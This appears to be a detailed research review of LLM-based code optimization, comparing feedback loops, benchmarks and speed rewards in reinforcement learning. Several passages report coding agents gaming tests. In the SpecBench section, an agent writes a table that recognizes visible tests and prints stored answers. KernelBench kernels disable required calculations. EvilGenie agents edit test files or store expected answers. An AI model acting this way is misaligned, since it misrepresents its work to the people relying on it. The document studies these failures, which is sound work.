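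In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) reran the loop with 11 newer open models and found defects in 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems, all of them in tests that GPT-3.5 had generated. Some tests expected the wrong answer, and some were empty. After repairing the tests, they measured that the optimized programs used 4% to 886% more energy than the human solutions in 42 of 44 configurations. The other two configurations would need about 3.4 million and 64 million runs per program to save as much energy as the loop used.

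### Feedback in words and feedback from running the code

*ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) introduced a Python benchmark, built from CodeNet contest solutions, to measure how much correctness is lost when a model makes programs faster. The test set has 48 problems and 794 pairs of slower and faster programs. Each test problem has an average of 3.3 public tests, which the rewriting loop can use, and 20 private tests for the final score. The model starts from a correct program, so any failure is an error it introduced while trying to speed the program up.

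After a first attempt without feedback, Waghjale and colleagues compared three ways to continue. In the first, the model criticizes its own code in words, without running it. In the second, it receives the raw results from the public tests: error messages if the program fails, and time and memory if it passes. The third combines the two, so the model sees the results and writes a critique of them before it rewrites the code. Each cell gives the share of correct programs and the average speedup:

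| Feedback | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 66.6%, 1.64× | 29.8%, 2.11× | 57.5%, 1.44× |
| Words | 47.8%, 2.72× | 13.6%, 2.73× | 15.8%, 2.02× |
| Test results | 60.8%, 2.19× | 27.4%, 2.34× | 54.6%, 1.51× |
| Both | 58.8%, 2.39× | 19.6%, 3.54× | 16.2%, 1.37× |

In a study by Waghjale and colleagues, all three kinds of feedback reduced correctness for all six models. Test results reduced it the least, while feedback that included a written critique usually produced the largest speedups. When DeepSeek-Coder ran for up to four rounds, its share of correct programs kept falling. The researchers also fine-tuned models on contestants' histories of improving their own programs. Fine-tuning gave the highest correctness, about 70%, but a speedup of only 1.01×, so the models had presumably learned to change very little.

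It's hard to tell from the table which feedback a user should choose. If the averages cover only programs that passed, a method that breaks the difficult programs is scored only on the easier ones. In that case, counting each failure as 1× would give GPT-4o 1.82× with feedback in words, 1.72× with test results and 1.82× with both. For CodeLlama, the figures would be 1.16×, 1.28× and 1.06×, which changes the order. These figures assume that the user notices every failure and goes back to the original program, but noticing every failure takes better tests than the three public ones.

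One of the paper's illustrations replaces an item-by-item search of a list with binary search, which works only if the list is sorted. Even on a sorted list, the two programs can return different positions when the number being searched for appears more than once. Three tests with sorted lists of distinct numbers would miss both problems.

ECCO's losses aren't directly comparable with EffiLearner's much smaller loss of half a point, because ECCO started only from correct programs, whereas EffiLearner's percentages include the many problems that the model had failed from the start. EffiLearner also checks each rewrite against the visible tests, which ECCO's loop with natural-language feedback can't do because it runs no code between rounds.

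### Comparing two versions of the same program

A profile shows where a program spends its time but not how to make it faster. *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) therefore shows the model two of its own programs. It samples three programs for a task and picks the fastest correct one. It then looks for the slowest correct program with a very similar structure and gives the model both, with a short profile of each. The model's new program joins the pool, and the process repeats once.

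In one example, the task is to count the valid attendance records of a given length. Of three sampled programs, one tried every possible record and reached the 30-second limit. The other two used the same efficient method, but one stored a full table of results and took 1,255 milliseconds, while the other stored only the last two rows and took 900. Given this pair, the model unrolled the inner loops, which cut the time to 562 milliseconds. In the second round, it replaced the rows with six plain variables, which cut the time to 100 milliseconds. This program still takes one step per day of the record, so the ninefold improvement over the 900-millisecond version is entirely a constant-factor gain.

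Hajizadeh and Jana also reran the earlier methods on the same models and benchmarks. These are the results on ENAMEL, a benchmark of 142 tasks, with the efficiency score followed by the share of correct programs. A score above 100 would mean the code is more efficient than an expert's solution.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 49.8, 83.8% | 56.4, 93.7% | 56.2, 94.4% |
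| ECCO, words | 36.2, 60.6% | 63.4, 85.9% | 45.7, 73.2% |
| ECCO, test results | 48.0, 75.4% | 71.0, 93.0% | 62.6, 91.6% |
| ECCO, both | 38.8, 68.3% | 66.9, 86.6% | 55.6, 84.5% |
| EffiLearner, five rounds | 54.8, 83.8% | 73.1, 94.4% | 70.4, 94.4% |
| EffiPair, best of three samples | 57.5, 86.6% | 71.2, 94.4% | 69.7, 95.1% |
| EffiPair, after two rounds | 59.7, 86.6% | 77.6, 94.4% | 72.5, 95.3% |

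EffiPair had the highest efficiency score on this benchmark and the two others. But taking the best of three samples without feedback did about as well as five rounds of EffiLearner. Feedback still helped in a separate test on ENAMEL with four recent models, where EffiPair beat the best of five samples by 3.8 to 7.6 points. The pairing itself contributed little, since giving the model only the fastest program and its profile came within 1.2 points of EffiPair for all four models, which is about as much as scores varied between runs.

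The correctness figures depend on how much the visible tests overlap with the final ones. EffiPair checks its candidates on 16 of ENAMEL's 20 scoring cases and on all of those in the Mercury benchmark, so a program fitted to those cases would also score well. EvalPerf is a better test because the loops check candidates on an average of at most 3.9 inputs per task, while the benchmark scores them on 285. There, EffiPair's two rounds didn't reduce correctness for any of the three models. EffiLearner's five rounds lowered it for two of them by about 2.5 points, or roughly three tasks each. ECCO's loop with test results lowered GPT-4o mini's correctness from 82.2% to 67.8%.

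The gains nearly disappeared in real projects. On 125 tasks from SWE-Perf, which come from performance fixes in Python repositories, sampling several patches and keeping the fastest correct one gave an average improvement of 1.21%, and adding the paired feedback gave 1.24%.

### Why more rounds favor programs fitted to the tests

The work needed to handle every allowed input limits how fast a correct program can be. A program fitted to the visible tests can skip some of that work, so it will often be the fastest program that passes them.

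Best-of-k already tends to select incorrect programs that are fitted to the checks, and a loop also starts later rewrites from them. Once the loop accepts one that is faster than any correct program, no correct program can replace it. If each round has a 1% chance of producing such a program, the loop has about a 10% chance of ending with one after 10 rounds, and a 63% chance after 100.

Feedback can also make an incorrect program more likely to pass the tests in each round, because a model given the tests can write code for those cases. EffiLearner includes a test case in its prompt. Hajizadeh and Jana leave the benchmark's tests out of their prompt for this reason, although their loop still uses the tests to choose among programs.

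Passing a few visible tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Waghjale and colleagues collected 157 pairs in which the starting program passed all of its public tests but failed some of the private ones. Tests written by the model can also pass wrong programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the tests that Reflexion, a code-repair loop, generated for a set of simple Python tasks, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes.

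*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme example of a loop choosing the wrong program. The researchers asked coding agents to build large programs from scratch, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. For the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it. This task rewarded passing tests rather than speed, but the selection rule is the same.

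Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 points for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

### Public speedups that disappeared in private

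Zhao and colleagues also include an earlier study of theirs on optimizing for speed. It uses 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors). The loop receives a public score, which is the speedup of the kernel on its own. The private score is the training speed of a full AI model that uses the new kernel. The study counts a result as a hack when the public speedup is above 1× but the private speedup is not, or when the private evaluation fails.

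A second set of ten tasks comes from ALE-Bench, which asks for good approximate solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing. There, a hack is an improvement on the public test cases that doesn't carry over to the full private set. These are the hacking rates after 100 steps of search:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
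| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

More search made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain but no private one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

Some of the kernels labeled as hacks did cheat, for instance by turning off calculations needed for training or by working only for a few input shapes. But a correct and faster kernel can also count as a hack. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and the loop makes it twice as fast, training as a whole speeds up by only about 1%, which timing noise could hide. The hack rates therefore measure how often the public score was misleading, and that happened more often than the models wrote improper code.

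Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce hacking with a critique step. The model looks back over the search so far, judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark, and carries any warning into later prompts. The step adds no tests and doesn't change the score. These are the rates averaged over the three models:

| When the model critiques the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
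| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why critiques should work at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so some of the drop on KernelBench may be due to chance. Critiques after each new best score helped on KernelBench and hurt on ALE-Bench, although ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect well. In both cases, the loop still chose programs by their public score, regardless of any warning in the prompt.

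A follow-up from the same company, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), changed the search procedure instead. The researchers had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls another agent's search, and kept a rewrite only if it improved the second agent's scores on data hidden from that agent. On separate kernel tasks, the hacking rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. The rate may have fallen because the selection favored agents whose solutions held up on hidden data, although it did not directly reward less hacking.

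Reading the code can sometimes catch a hack better than hidden tests can. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model that read the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Reading the code can also reveal changes that no test of the output would show, such as an attack on the timer.

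### Two errors that passed the tests

*SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) finds the slowest parts of a program and prompts a model to choose from a catalog of 43 optimization techniques. The model then rewrites the code and revises it once using new measurements. The average speedup on five large Java applications was 1.54×. A manual review showed that tests can miss problems in the rewritten code.

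Peng and colleagues read every optimized program that had passed its tests and found two incorrect optimizations. One was among 145 short C++ programs from HumanEval, which have about ten tests each. The model had removed the program's core function, and the program still passed its tests. The other was in PMD, a tool that looks for problems in Java code. The optimized version gave different results from the original on 2 of the 601 files it analyzed.

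The system skips classes that no test reaches, but PMD's tests ran only about 76% of the lines in the classes it changed, leaving the rest unchecked. Two errors is a low count, and much lower than the hacking rates on KernelBench, but it includes only the errors reviewers noticed. Reviewers are much more likely to overlook an overflow that happens only on large inputs than a missing function.

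## 2024 to 2025: Putting speed into the training reward for source code

Reinforcement learning with a speed reward measures the programs a model writes and uses the results to train it. Most rewriting loops also measure programs but leave the model unchanged, and supervised training on pairs such as PIE's doesn't measure the model's own output. With a speed reward, researchers have to decide how much to reward a speedup relative to a correct answer.

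### Rewarding any improvement

In an early attempt from December 2023, *PerfRL* (Duan, Kanakaris and colleagues, 2023) trained CodeT5, a small model with 60 million parameters, on PIE's Python programs. The reward is 0 if the program doesn't compile, 1 if it crashes, times out or fails a test, 1.3 if it passes every test, and 2 if it also runs faster than the original.

The training method, RRHF, uses only the order of these values. It penalizes the model for giving a lower-ranked program a higher probability than a higher-ranked one, and also trains the model to imitate the best program in each group. A 1.01× speedup and a 10× speedup therefore count the same. The programs ran on real hardware, so an unchanged copy could reach the top level if timing noise made it look faster.

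Most of CodeT5's own samples failed at first, so Duan and colleagues added the human programmer's faster version to every group. Part of the training was therefore still imitation. The trained model sped up 2.8% of the test programs, compared with 0.5% after supervised training alone. The reported average speedup of 4.93× appears to cover only the programs that became faster. Counting all the others as 1× would lower it to about 1.11×. By the same calculation, CodeGen 16B, a much larger model without this training, gets 1.10×, and OpenAI's Codex gets 1.24×.

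### Rewarding the size of the speedup

Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, made the reward grow with the speedup. They started with CodeContests, DeepMind's archive of 13,610 contest problems, which doesn't record running times. They ran the correct C++, Java and Python submissions on each problem's tests, usually 5 to 20 of them, and recorded the average time. For these problems, the reward is

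$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program is incorrect} \\ \dfrac{t_{\text{median}}}{t_{\text{new}}} - 1 & \text{if it is correct,} \end{cases}$$

where the median is over the human submissions. A correct program that takes twice the median time scores −0.5, and one that takes a tenth of it scores 9. However slow a correct program is, it scores above −1, so it always beats a program that fails the tests. This is the reward that Wei and colleagues later used for assembly, minus 1 and with a different baseline. It has the same weakness, because a wrong program that passes the tests has no upper limit on its reward.

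Contest programs differ from scientific software, so Nichols and colleagues also had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 10,000 problems, each with a fast and a slow solution. These problems had no tests or running times, so the reward came from a second language model trained on pairs of faster and slower programs. It scored the faster program higher in 93% of held-out pairs. The code for the synthetic problems was never run during reinforcement learning, so only the reward model could penalize wrong answers. To train it to do so, the researchers used incorrect programs for about 5% of the slow examples in its contest data.

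The researchers compared three ways of training DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B: supervised training on fast solutions, an adapted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), and PPO with the reward above. DPO takes pairs of existing programs and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. PPO produced the fastest code on all four code-generation benchmarks, followed by the adapted DPO, supervised training and the original model. PPO also improved correctness the most.

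On the serial problems in ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming, PPO raised the expected speedup over the reference code from 0.9× to 1.6×. On problems that use OpenMP, a system for dividing work among processor cores, it rose from 1.9× to 4.5×. The 4.5× figure compares an eight-core program with a sequential one, so much of it comes from the extra cores. When asked to optimize the 30 numerical programs in PolyBench, the PPO model had an expected speedup above 1× on 26 and reached 22.4× on one that multiplies matrices. Many of these gains came from unrolling loops or reading memory in a more cache-friendly order, which speeds up a program by a constant factor.

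PPO and the preference method both started from the supervised model and trained on additional data, so some of their lead over it may come from the extra training. Comparing the two with each other is fairer because they used the same data.

Capping the reward can limit the damage from a wrong program that passes the tests. In *ACECode* (2024), Yang, Kang and colleagues gave correct programs a reward between 0.5 and 1, with the maximum for matching the fastest human solution they had collected. Programs that failed a test got −0.3, and those that failed to compile got −0.5. A fake 100× speedup therefore gets no more reward than a correct program that matches the fastest human solution. Across four models of about 7 billion parameters, correctness rose by 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points, but typical running time fell by only 0.5% to 10.9%.

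### Venus and percentile scores

In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite a program repeatedly. In each round, the model receives the problem, the current program, and that program's test result, running time and memory use. If there is no starting program, the model writes one.

They also built Venus, a benchmark of LeetCode problems with an average of 106.6 human solutions per problem in Python. After filtering, 984 problems remained for reinforcement learning and 300 for testing. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote a program that generates test inputs, and the researchers kept a test only if all the collected human solutions gave the same output. This removes invalid and ambiguous tests, but the remaining ones may still miss some mistakes. The generator they print, for the game of Nim, includes small inputs as well as the largest 32-bit integer, which can expose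 an overflow.

Venus measures speed by percentile. A program that is at least as fast as 70 of 100 human solutions scores 70, and the benchmark averages these scores over all problems. Percentiles make problems with very different running times comparable, but they don't show the size of a speedup. Saving a millisecond can raise the score a lot when many human solutions have nearly the same running time, while a tenfold speedup adds nothing if the program was already faster than all of them.

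No model's speed score exceeds its percentage of correct programs, so failures presumably count as 0. If so, dividing the speed score by the share of correct programs estimates how fast those programs are. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 89.11% of the problems and had a speed score of 56.85, so by this estimate its correct programs are at about the 64th percentile.

### Supervised, preference and GRPO training across rounds

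Du and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with supervised examples, DPO and GRPO. These are the results on Venus, with the percentile among correct programs calculated as above:

| Training | Rounds | Correct | Speed score | Percentile among correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 4 | 48.33% | 26.61 | 55 |
| Supervised | 10 | 48.67% | 26.78 | 55 |
| DPO | 4 | 51.67% | 28.45 | 55 |
| GRPO | 4 | 57.00% | 40.81 | 72 |
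| GRPO | 10 | 61.67% | 45.17 | 73 |

The supervised model gained almost nothing after the fourth round, and Du and colleagues report that DPO also leveled off. GRPO kept improving, and its correctness rose from 47% at the start to 62%. Most of the later improvement came from solving more problems, since the percentile among correct programs barely changed between rounds 4 and 10.

However, the three methods did not get equal training. The supervised and DPO models each trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and had produced little speedup on PIE. The GRPO model first trained all its weights on 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that included written reasoning, then went through 20 epochs of reinforcement learning. GRPO's lead may therefore come partly from the reasoning, the better examples and the longer training, as well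 as from the reward.

Removing the execution feedback after training gives a better idea of what the GRPO model learned from it. At round 4, without test results or measurements in the prompt, the scores changed as follows:

| Training | Correct | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.33% → 46.33% | 26.61 → 25.41 |
| DPO | 51.67% → 50.33% | 28.45 → 27.33 |
| GRPO | 57.00% → 52.51% | 40.81 → 34.15 |

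The GRPO model lost the most when it no longer received feedback on how its last program ran, so it had learned to use that feedback. But even without feedback, it scored higher than the other two models did with feedback, and it kept a little more than half of its speed lead over the DPO model. Much of what it learned therefore helps even without feedback.

A separate comparison supports reinforcement learning less clearly. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with several methods and tested it on two benchmarks. On Mercury, which uses LeetCode problems, GRPO raised the efficiency score from 74.80 to 79.15, while DPO lowered it to 72.23. On EvalPerf, DPO scored 87.61 and GRPO scored 83.96.

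Supervised training lowered the Mercury score to 66.36, even though the researchers trained only on the fastest correct program the model had written for each problem. They suggest that on hard problems the few correct programs were often brute-force solutions, so the model learned to write slow code. Reinforcement learning can overcome this if the model occasionally finds a faster correct program during training.

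Feng and colleagues also found that GRPO improved code speed quickly but lost correctness late in training. They suspect the cause is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If two correct programs score 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 2. A tiny difference, which may be measurement error, therefore gets the same weight as a large one. RLOO, a related method that compares each program with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the spread, kept correctness higher (89.92% against 87.50% on Mercury) but improved speed less.

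The choice of timing inputs involved a similar trade-off. Adding inputs that separate fast algorithms from slow ones raised GRPO's efficiency score on Mercury from 76.90 to 79.15 but lowered correctness from 90.70% to 87.50%. The researchers say this trade-off is worst where the tests cover too little.

### Can a fast wrong program win?

If a reward adds a correctness score to a speed score, a program that fails the tests can score higher than a correct one. For example, if the reward is the speedup, plus 1 for passing all the tests, a correct program that is no faster than the original scores 1 + 1 = 2. A program that immediately prints 0 fails the tests, but if it runs five times as fast, it scores 5 + 0 = 5. Better tests wouldn't fix this, because the program already fails the existing ones.

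Afterburner's reward is also a sum:

$$r = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}{t_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

The format term is 1 if the answer has its reasoning and code in the required places, and −1 otherwise. The correctness term is 1 for fixing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a passing one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one broken, and −1 for breaking a passing one. The last term can measure memory instead of time. The function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. A program can't save more than all of its running time, so the speed bonus never exceeds 0.23.

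The main formula has no safeguard against fast wrong programs, but the training details add one: the speed term is 0 if the new program fails its tests. For a starting program that already passes, the rewards work out like this:

| New program | Format | Correctness | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10× as fast | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Correct, 2× as fast | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
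| Correct, same speed | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Correct, half as fast | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| Wrong, 10× as fast | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |

A correct program in the right format can't score below 0.15, so the fast, wrong program always scores lower. Even without the safeguard, it would score about −0.09, because the correctness term has much more weight. Afterburner therefore avoids the problem in the simple example.

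The small speed bonus also reduces the influence of wrong programs that pass the tests. In the earlier example of four programs for one prompt, a plain speedup reward made a correct 1.4× program less likely because a wrong program passed the tests and ran at 10×. With Afterburner's reward, the program that fails scores −0.30, the correct one at the original speed 0.45, the correct 1.4× one 0.53 and the wrong one 0.66. The average is 0.34, so both correct programs become more likely, though the wrong one still gains the most. However, the reward gives only a weak incentive for large improvements, since going from 2× to 10× adds less than 0.08.

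*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every correct program above every failed one. Failed programs score from −0.05 to 0.10, depending on how far they get before failing, and correct ones score at least 0.15. Above that, the reward depends mainly on how much of the gap between a baseline program and an expert's program the new one closes. On the paper's benchmark, Qwen3 32B went from 11.1% to 54.6% correct, and its average share of the gap closed, counting failures as 0, rose from 8.1% to 38.6%. Dividing by the share correct gives the average for correct programs alone, which was about 73% before training and 71% after. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from writing more correct programs, although the newly solved problems were probably harder to optimize.

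### More programs slower than every human solution

Afterburner's average rose, but its results also became more spread out. Chambon and colleagues point out that the share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% for the untrained Qwen 2.5 3B to 7.33% for the GRPO model after eight rounds. On 300 test problems, that is an increase from 1 program to 22. The number faster than every human solution rose by a similar amount, from 2 to 24.

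The untrained model failed 72% of the problems and the trained one failed 38.33%, so the untrained model produced fewer correct programs that could be slow. This explains only a small part of the increase, because the share of correct programs that were slower than every human solution also rose, from about 1% to 12%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the paper's model list shows the untrained model as the plain version of Qwen 2.5 3B, while training began from the instruction-tuned version.

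Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the wider exploration that also produced the very fast ones. The reward may have contributed too. Fixing a failing program in the correct format earns at least 0.40, however slow the result, while leaving it broken earns −0.05. Preferring a slow program to a broken one is sensible, but it encourages brute-force solutions to problems the model would otherwise fail. The loop keeps a new version only if it performs better, so for each of these 22 problems, eight rounds had not produced a correct program as fast as the slowest human solution.

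## 2025: Reinforcement learning on x86 assembly against gcc -O3

Wei and colleagues trained SuperCoder in 2025 with a reward equal to the speedup whenever its program passes the tests, whereas Afterburner's reward gives speed only a small weight. SuperCoder starts from assembly that `gcc -O3` has already optimized, where most source-level improvements are no longer available.

The first version of the work appeared in May 2025 as *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* and reported a 1.47× average speedup. Unless marked otherwise, the scores below come from a later version, which repeats the main measurements five times and compares SuperCoder with newer models. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026), reports the same results.

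### The programs and their tests

The model receives a C program and the x86-64 assembly that `gcc -O3` produces from it, and writes new assembly for the whole program. If it returns the `gcc -O3` assembly unchanged, the answer is correct but no faster.

Wei and colleagues took 8,072 programs from CodeNet, using 7,872 for training and 200 for evaluation. A typical program has 22 lines of C and 130 lines of assembly, and most contain loops.

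CodeNet has more than 8 million C and C++ submissions, and the researchers picked those that sped up the most when compiled with `-O3` instead of `-O0`. They wanted programs with complex logic and a baseline that was hard to beat. The average speedup was still only 2.65×, perhaps because many of the programs finish so quickly that much of the measured time is startup.

Each program has about nine tests, with inputs from the AlphaCode project. Many CodeNet submissions are wrong answers to their contest problem, so the researchers discarded AlphaCode's expected outputs and ran each original program to get new ones. This suits an optimizer, which should preserve what a program does, including its bugs. It works less well if the original has undefined behavior, such as reading a variable before setting it, because a valid optimization could change the output and fail the test.

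The evaluation tests execute 96.2% of the programs' lines and 87.3% of their branches. The prompt doesn't include the tests, so a model that gets one attempt can't tailor its code to them.

Wei and colleagues kept the evaluation programs out of training, but they don't describe also separating the two sets by contest problem, which PIE did. Some training programs may therefore solve the same problems as evaluation programs. This overlap probably matters less for making small edits to assembly than for learning a better algorithm.

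### Two rewards for the same program

SuperCoder's reward is 0 if the program fails to compile or fails any test, and the speedup otherwise. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward with partial credit. It gives −1 for a program that doesn't compile, the share of tests passed if at least one test fails, and 1 + α × speedup if every test passes. Suppose the `gcc -O3` program takes 10 milliseconds and has nine tests, and α is 5:

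| New program | SuperCoder's reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms, passes every test | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Unchanged copy, 10 ms | 1 | 6 |
| 20 ms, passes every test | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 ms, fails one test | 0 | 0.89 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −1 |

Under both rewards, the 4-millisecond program gains nothing from its speed because it fails a test, and even the slow correct program scores higher.

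Training with partial credit gave an average speedup of 1.38×, compared with 1.46× for the simpler reward. Wei and colleagues conclude that it is better to reward the final speedup directly. In the first version, they reasoned that the untrained model already passed the tests for 61% of programs, so it didn't need partial credit to get started.

But the two rewards are similar once they are put on the same scale. Subtracting 1 from each value in the right-hand column and dividing by 5 gives 1.25, 1, 0.5, −0.02 and −0.4. The rewards for correct programs then match the middle column exactly, and those for failures differ by at most 0.4. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages before each update, which removes most of the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant. This may be why changing α from 5 to 10 made almost no difference. The 1.38× result is also within the margin of error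 for SuperCoder's own score, so the experiment is weak evidence against partial credit.

### Training

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which passed the tests more often than any other model they evaluated. To keep the method general, they avoided models built for compiler work. PPO training made one pass through the data in 492 batches of 16 programs, on four A100 GPUs.

They trained a second copy with GRPO and a third with supervised fine-tuning. For the supervised copy, they sampled eight answers from the untrained model for each program and used the best as the training example. This resembles SILO's self-imitation, except that the model doesn't collect better examples as it improves.

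Wei and colleagues timed each program by running it 13 times on each input with Hyperfine, discarding the first three runs and averaging the rest. Repetition reduces the noise that Shypula and colleagues found with Hyperfine but doesn't remove it. A model trained on one computer may also learn optimizations that suit features of that computer's processor, such as its cache size, and Wei and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to another computer.

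### What the averages hide

As in PIE's averages, failed and slower outputs count as 1×. The last column estimates the average for passing programs alone, by removing the failures from the published average:

| Model | Compiled | Passed all tests | Average speedup | Average if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 77.9% | 61.4% | 1.10× | 1.16× |
| SuperCoder, PPO | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.46× | 1.48× |
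| SuperCoder, GRPO | 95.0% | 94.7% | 1.44× | 1.46× |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.5% | 92.5% | 1.39× | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.0% | 51.5% | 1.43× | 1.83× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 37.0% | 1.30× | 1.81× |
| LLM Compiler 13B | 60.5% | 59.5% | 1.34× | 1.57× |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 1.13× | 3.2× |

SuperCoder and Claude Opus 4 have nearly the same average speedup. Opus fails almost half the time but makes a program much faster when it succeeds, while SuperCoder rarely fails but has smaller gains. With good tests, the two would be about equally useful on these programs, but without them Opus would be much riskier, since 77 of its 200 programs compiled and then failed.

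SuperCoder produced only two programs like that, compared with about 33 for the untrained model. Most of its remaining failures are programs that don't compile. All three trained models stop at a compilation rate of 95% or 96%, which suggests a shared cause. One possible cause is the 2,000-token limit on each answer during training, since a 130-line program may already use most of that.

Before training, the model passed the tests for about 123 of the 200 programs, but at least three-quarters of the 200 showed no measurable speedup, so many of its passing answers were probably copies of GCC's assembly or close to it. After PPO training, three-quarters of the programs ran at least 1.17× as fast as GCC's version, and the median was 1.35×. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model to produce faster code as well as to avoid errors.

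Opus's median speedup of 1.58× is harder to explain. It covers all 200 programs, including 97 failures counted as 1×, so all but about three of the 103 passing programs must have reached roughly 1.58× or more. So few small gains would be strange across such different programs. The speedup may come partly from something most of them share, such as how they handle input and output. Some edits that passed the tests also removed security checks that GCC had added.

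LLM Compiler 13B averaged a 1.34× speedup without any training for speed. Meta had trained this version on LLVM IR, assembly and compiler emulation but not yet on choosing passes, and it evidently learned enough about assembly to improve it. The 7B version passed almost as often but averaged only 1.09×. The versions that Meta had further fine-tuned, to choose passes for smaller code and to disassemble programs, passed no more than 2% of the time. Wei and colleagues didn't train LLM Compiler with their reward, so it's unclear whether it would have been a better starting point than Qwen.

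Several strong general models did very badly. DeepSeek-R1 produced nothing that compiled, because it spent its whole answer discussing possible optimizations. This result reflects the length limit more than the model's grasp of assembly. GPT-4o's programs compiled 81% of the time but passed only 5% of the time. They often left out parts of the stack setup and crashed, or called `scanf` without putting the arguments in the right registers.

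### Reinforcement learning or imitation

Over five runs, the 95% confidence intervals for average speedup were 1.46 ± 0.12 for PPO, 1.44 ± 0.07 for GRPO and 1.39 ± 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. The intervals overlap, so the data don't show that reinforcement learning produced faster code than supervised fine-tuning did. PPO's advantage in correctness is clearer but amounts to only five programs out of 200.

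These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The PPO model passed exactly 95.0% of the time in all five runs, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had trained five separate models. More likely, they evaluated one trained model five times. If so, the intervals reflect variation in timing and perhaps in sampling, but not variation between training runs.

The supervised result came from training only on examples that the untrained model wrote. Wei and colleagues also found that the best of eight samples from the untrained model was almost as fast on average as a single sample from SuperCoder. The untrained model could therefore already write most of these improvements occasionally, and training made them likely on the first attempt.

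After training, SuperCoder could still find faster programs when sampled more than once. The best of eight samples averaged a 1.93× speedup. Like PIE's best-of-eight results, this figure calls for caution because the same tests are used to select the program and to score it.

Letting a model revise its program also helped, and SuperCoder benefited the most. Each new prompt included the compiler errors, the failed tests or the successful program from the previous attempt. Because these prompts revealed the failed tests, a high score after several rounds is weaker evidence of correctness than the same score on a first attempt.

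Changing the prompt helped less. With two worked examples in the prompt, Opus's pass rate fell from 51.5% to 15.0%. SuperCoder's fell from 95.0% to 90.5%, though its average speedup rose to 1.59×. With four examples, SuperCoder's pass rate was 81.0% and its average speedup was 1.54×. An automatic method for improving prompts raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 5.0% to 7.5% and left its speedup almost unchanged.

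### Programs chosen at random

Choosing programs with large compiler gains could have made the results unrepresentative, so Wei and colleagues tested another 200 randomly chosen CodeNet programs. SuperCoder passed 93.5% of the time and averaged a 1.57× speedup, slightly better than on the main set. The untrained model passed 40.0% of the time and averaged 1.07×.

On randomly chosen programs, Opus's average speedup dropped from 1.43× to 1.10×, even though its pass rate fell only to 43.0%. By the table's method, its passing programs averaged about 1.23×, compared with 1.61× for SuperCoder, which also had a higher pass rate.

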